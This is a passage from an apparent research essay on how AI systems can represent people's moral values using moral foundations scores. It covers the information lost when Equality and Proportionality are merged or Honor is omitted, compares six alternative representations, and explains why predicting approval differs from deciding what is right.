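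A model that exactly matched the average Norwegian scores would reflect none of the disagreements among Norwegians. With five scores, the squared distance from the average that Andersen and Dichas use has a mean of 5 among Norwegians themselves. Gemma 4-E4B started at 3.65 and reached 2.05, so it was closer to the average than a typical Norwegian even before they gave it a persona.

| Work | Use of the foundations | List |
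|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Features | Original five |
| *Just a strange pic* | Features | Six, with Equality and Proportionality |
| Wu and colleagues | Training targets | Original five |
| Chen and colleagues | Training targets | Six, with Liberty |
| Yu and colleagues | Steering | Original five |
| Andersen and Dichas | Profile of a population | Original five |
| *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* | Profiles of users | Original five |
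| Greco and colleagues | Profiles of invented people | Six, with Equality and Proportionality |

### What merging Equality and Proportionality costs

Suppose an assistant has to predict how much each user will approve of a bonus for the hardest worker. Let E and P be the user's Equality and Proportionality scores, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Leaving out noise, the user's approval is

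y = aE + bP

The variance of y, which is what the assistant has to explain, is a² + b² + 2abr.

An assistant with a single Fairness score has only F = (E + P)/2. The variance of F is (1 + r)/2, and its covariance with y is (a + b)(1 + r)/2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the best coefficient for F, which is a + b. The variance that F explains is the square of this coefficient times the variance of F:

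(a + b)²(1 + r)/2

With the made-up values a = −0.6, b = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the two separate scores explain 0.36 + 0.09 − 0.072 = 0.378. The merged score explains 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.054, about 14% as much. People with opposite priorities can get the same Fairness score, as Ana and Ben do, so the assistant cannot tell them apart.

The variance lost by merging two scores is (a − b)²(1 − r)/2, where a and b are the scores' effects and r is their correlation. Merging therefore loses no variance when the two scores have the same effect, and little when they are almost perfectly correlated.

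| a | b | r | Explained by two scores | Explained by one | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.054 | 14% |
| −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.216 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.522 | 0.486 | 93% |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 100% |

Real data show the same contrast. In the mostly American sample of Atari and colleagues, Equality and Proportionality had a correlation of only 0.02. The correlations they report imply that the two scores together would explain about 33% of the variation in support for redistributing income, while their average would explain only about 10%. For preference for merit, which rises with both scores, the figures are about 42% and 41%. A developer can therefore safely average the scores for some predictions but not for others, and needs data on both scores to find out which.

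Using Fairness as a training target creates a problem that explained variance does not measure. If a developer rewards a model for scoring 4 out of 5 on Fairness, the model can reach that score with 5 for Equality and 3 for Proportionality, or the reverse. The two models could give opposite advice about the bonus.

### What a missing foundation does

A developer who has kept people's answers to the individual questions can separate merged dimensions by rescoring those answers. Rescoring doesn't help with a concern that the questionnaire never covered.

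Suppose that judgments of a man who ignores an insult to his family depend on Loyalty (L) and Honor (H):

y = cL + dH

Let q be the correlation between L and H. If a system has no Honor score, its coefficient for Loyalty becomes c + dq, because Loyalty gets the credit for the part of Honor that goes with it. The rest of Honor's effect, d²(1 − q²), is lost. Suppose that c = 0.2 and d = 0.5 in two countries, but that Honor is more closely tied to Loyalty in one of them:

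| | Correlation q | Apparent effect of Loyalty | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Country B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 80% |

A researcher would conclude that Loyalty matters twice as much in country A, although its true effect is the same in both countries. A system trained in country A would also give Loyalty too much weight when used in country B.

Ordinary testing can miss this. If 95% of the test users come from places where Honor has little effect on these judgments, the average error will barely change even if the system fails for the other 5%. Developers therefore need to report errors separately for each population.

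### Six remedies

The table shows what each remedy might record about Reza, who believes he must defend his wife when a stranger insults her.

| Remedy | What the system records about Reza | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| A longer list | A high Honor score | Large surveys |
| A list for each culture | A high score on a local qeirat scale | A service in one country |
| An "other" category | "Other", with a short note | Finding gaps in a list |
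| Dimensions learned from data | A position on a scale with no obvious name | Predicting ratings |
| Several lists side by side | Loyalty on one list, Family and Heroism on another | Research and audits |
| Free text | "Thinks a husband must defend his wife from insults" | Personal assistants |

A longer list of dimensions keeps scores comparable between people, and splitting Fairness into Equality and Proportionality shows that it can capture information a shorter list misses. But adding Honor and Liberty to the MFQ-2 at six items each would lengthen it from 36 questions to 48, and neither concern has a scale that works across many countries. A longer list also leaves a classifier with fewer training examples of each label.

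With a separate list for each culture, researchers can include values such as qeirat without asking everyone about them. The main objection is that people within a country differ greatly. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive online comments were. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for wider regions.

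These figures probably understate the role of culture, because all participants had to be fluent in English and took part in it. Some of the individual differences may also reflect how people habitually use the rating scale. Even so, a system that assigns values by nationality would misjudge many people. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* also warns against treating countries as cultures. Local lists make more sense when local researchers build them for a service that operates in one country, and when users can correct their own profiles.

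Adding an "other" category is the easiest remedy. If annotators choose it for 5% of moral comments in one country and 30% in another, the list probably fits the second country badly. But "other" can't predict much, since it groups a man who values honor with a woman who objects to waste. It works best as a temporary label for comments that someone regularly reads and sorts.

Developers can also let an algorithm find the dimensions, which avoids choosing a theory, but the result still depends on which questions were asked and who answered them. Li and colleagues reduced 21 psychological measures, including the foundation scores, to three factors that they call "weakly interpretable". One loosely contrasts authority with concern for everyone's welfare. Such a factor might help predict ratings, but users could hardly check whether their score on it was right.

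Learned groups can also reproduce the flaws of the questionnaire behind them. *D3CODE* (2024) sorted raters into six groups by their MFQ-2 scores. The group that agreed most with every foundation came mostly from India and its neighbors, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. The group that agreed least with most of the foundations came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania, and China and its neighbors. The algorithm may have grouped people partly by how readily they agree with statements, which would indicate little about their values.

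Using several lists helps show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of list. Researchers could pair the MFQ-2 with Curry's seven concerns, for which *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* provides a Persian questionnaire. If a model seems closer to Americans than to Iranians on both lists, the finding is more convincing than if it holds on only one. The drawbacks are longer questionnaires and double counting, since Loyalty in the MFQ-2 overlaps with Group in Curry's list. Both lists can also miss the same value, as these do with honesty.

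Free text avoids a fixed list altogether. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much of the benefit of seeing the original ratings survived in the description:

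share kept = (error with no information − error with description) / (error with no information − error with past ratings)

For example, if the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the past ratings and 0.93 with the description, the description keeps 0.07/0.10 = 70% of the reduction in error. The actual share was above 70% in all four large datasets. The descriptions also predicted ratings better than demographic details did in every dataset that included those details, except one on American political opinions, where party loyalties are very informative.

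These results are promising, but the 70% refers to information useful for predicting similar ratings, not to everything a person values. Someone whose past ratings all concern rude comments may have strong views about honor that never appear in the description. The model that writes the description may also favor familiar Western concepts. Thousands of written descriptions are hard to average or compare between countries, so free text suits an assistant better than a survey. An assistant's user can read and correct the description, which is difficult with a score of 3.4 for Loyalty.

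As a compromise, Sorensen and colleagues also assigned people to a few groups, each with a written description. Two groups kept 60% of the useful information about toxicity ratings and 51% about political opinions, but the method worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. Grouping people also reduces the need to store a detailed moral profile of every user.

### Representing a value without endorsing it

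A better list of foundations would help a system predict what people moralize, but it would not help it determine what is right. Developers can easily lose this distinction when they use foundations as training targets. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained models to explain whether a reply agrees with the relevant foundations and, if it doesn't, to revise it until it does. This treats agreement with a foundation as a standard of correctness. That may be harmless when a model revises an insult to agree with Care, but a reply that encourages a soldier to report an abusive officer could conflict with Authority and still be right.

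Human averages are no better as a moral standard. Kirgis asks whether developers should aim to match a human baseline, perhaps adjusted to each user's politics and culture, and leaves the question open. A system that matched its users would copy their prejudices, though it would also be familiar to them.

Honor-based retaliation shows why a system may need to represent a value that it should not act on. Suppose a young woman asks an assistant whether to tell her brothers about a boyfriend they would disapprove of. In some families, telling them could put her in danger. An assistant that doesn't represent honor might treat this as an ordinary question about trust and advise her to be open. An assistant that represents how her brothers might see the relationship can ask whether she is safe and suggest confidential help. It is also more likely to detect the threat if one of the brothers asks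 for help finding her address.

The risk comes from using the same prediction to decide what to do. Suppose a system chooses the action with the highest total approval. If nine relatives approve of punishing the woman at +1 each and she opposes it at −5, the total is +4, so the system helps to punish her. Adding an Honor score would make this system more dangerous because the system would predict the relatives' approval more accurately. The developer needs a separate rule, such as never helping anyone threaten or injure another person, however many people approve.

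Critics can object that whoever writes these rules decides whose values count. Davani and colleagues warn that safety rules fitted to some groups' values would marginalize everyone else's. A ban on helping with violence is easy to defend, and many people in honor cultures would support it. It is harder to decide whether to help a father write a letter urging his daughter to come home for the sake of the family's name. A designer in California might see coercion where the father, and perhaps the daughter, sees an ordinary appeal to duty. If designers act on their own values and merely represent everyone else's, the distinction lets them impose their morality.

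This is a strong objection to vague or secret rules, but not to having rules at all. A system without limits isn't neutral either, since it helps whoever is asking. Designers can make the rules fairer by basing them on what an action does to other people, not on which foundation motivates it. A system that won't help a brother threaten his sister for the sake of honor should also refuse to help an employee threaten a whistleblower out of loyalty to the company. Designers should also publish the rules and consult people who live with the values in question, including the women whose conduct honor codes restrict. Those people will sometimes disagree, and the designers will still have to decide what the rules should be.
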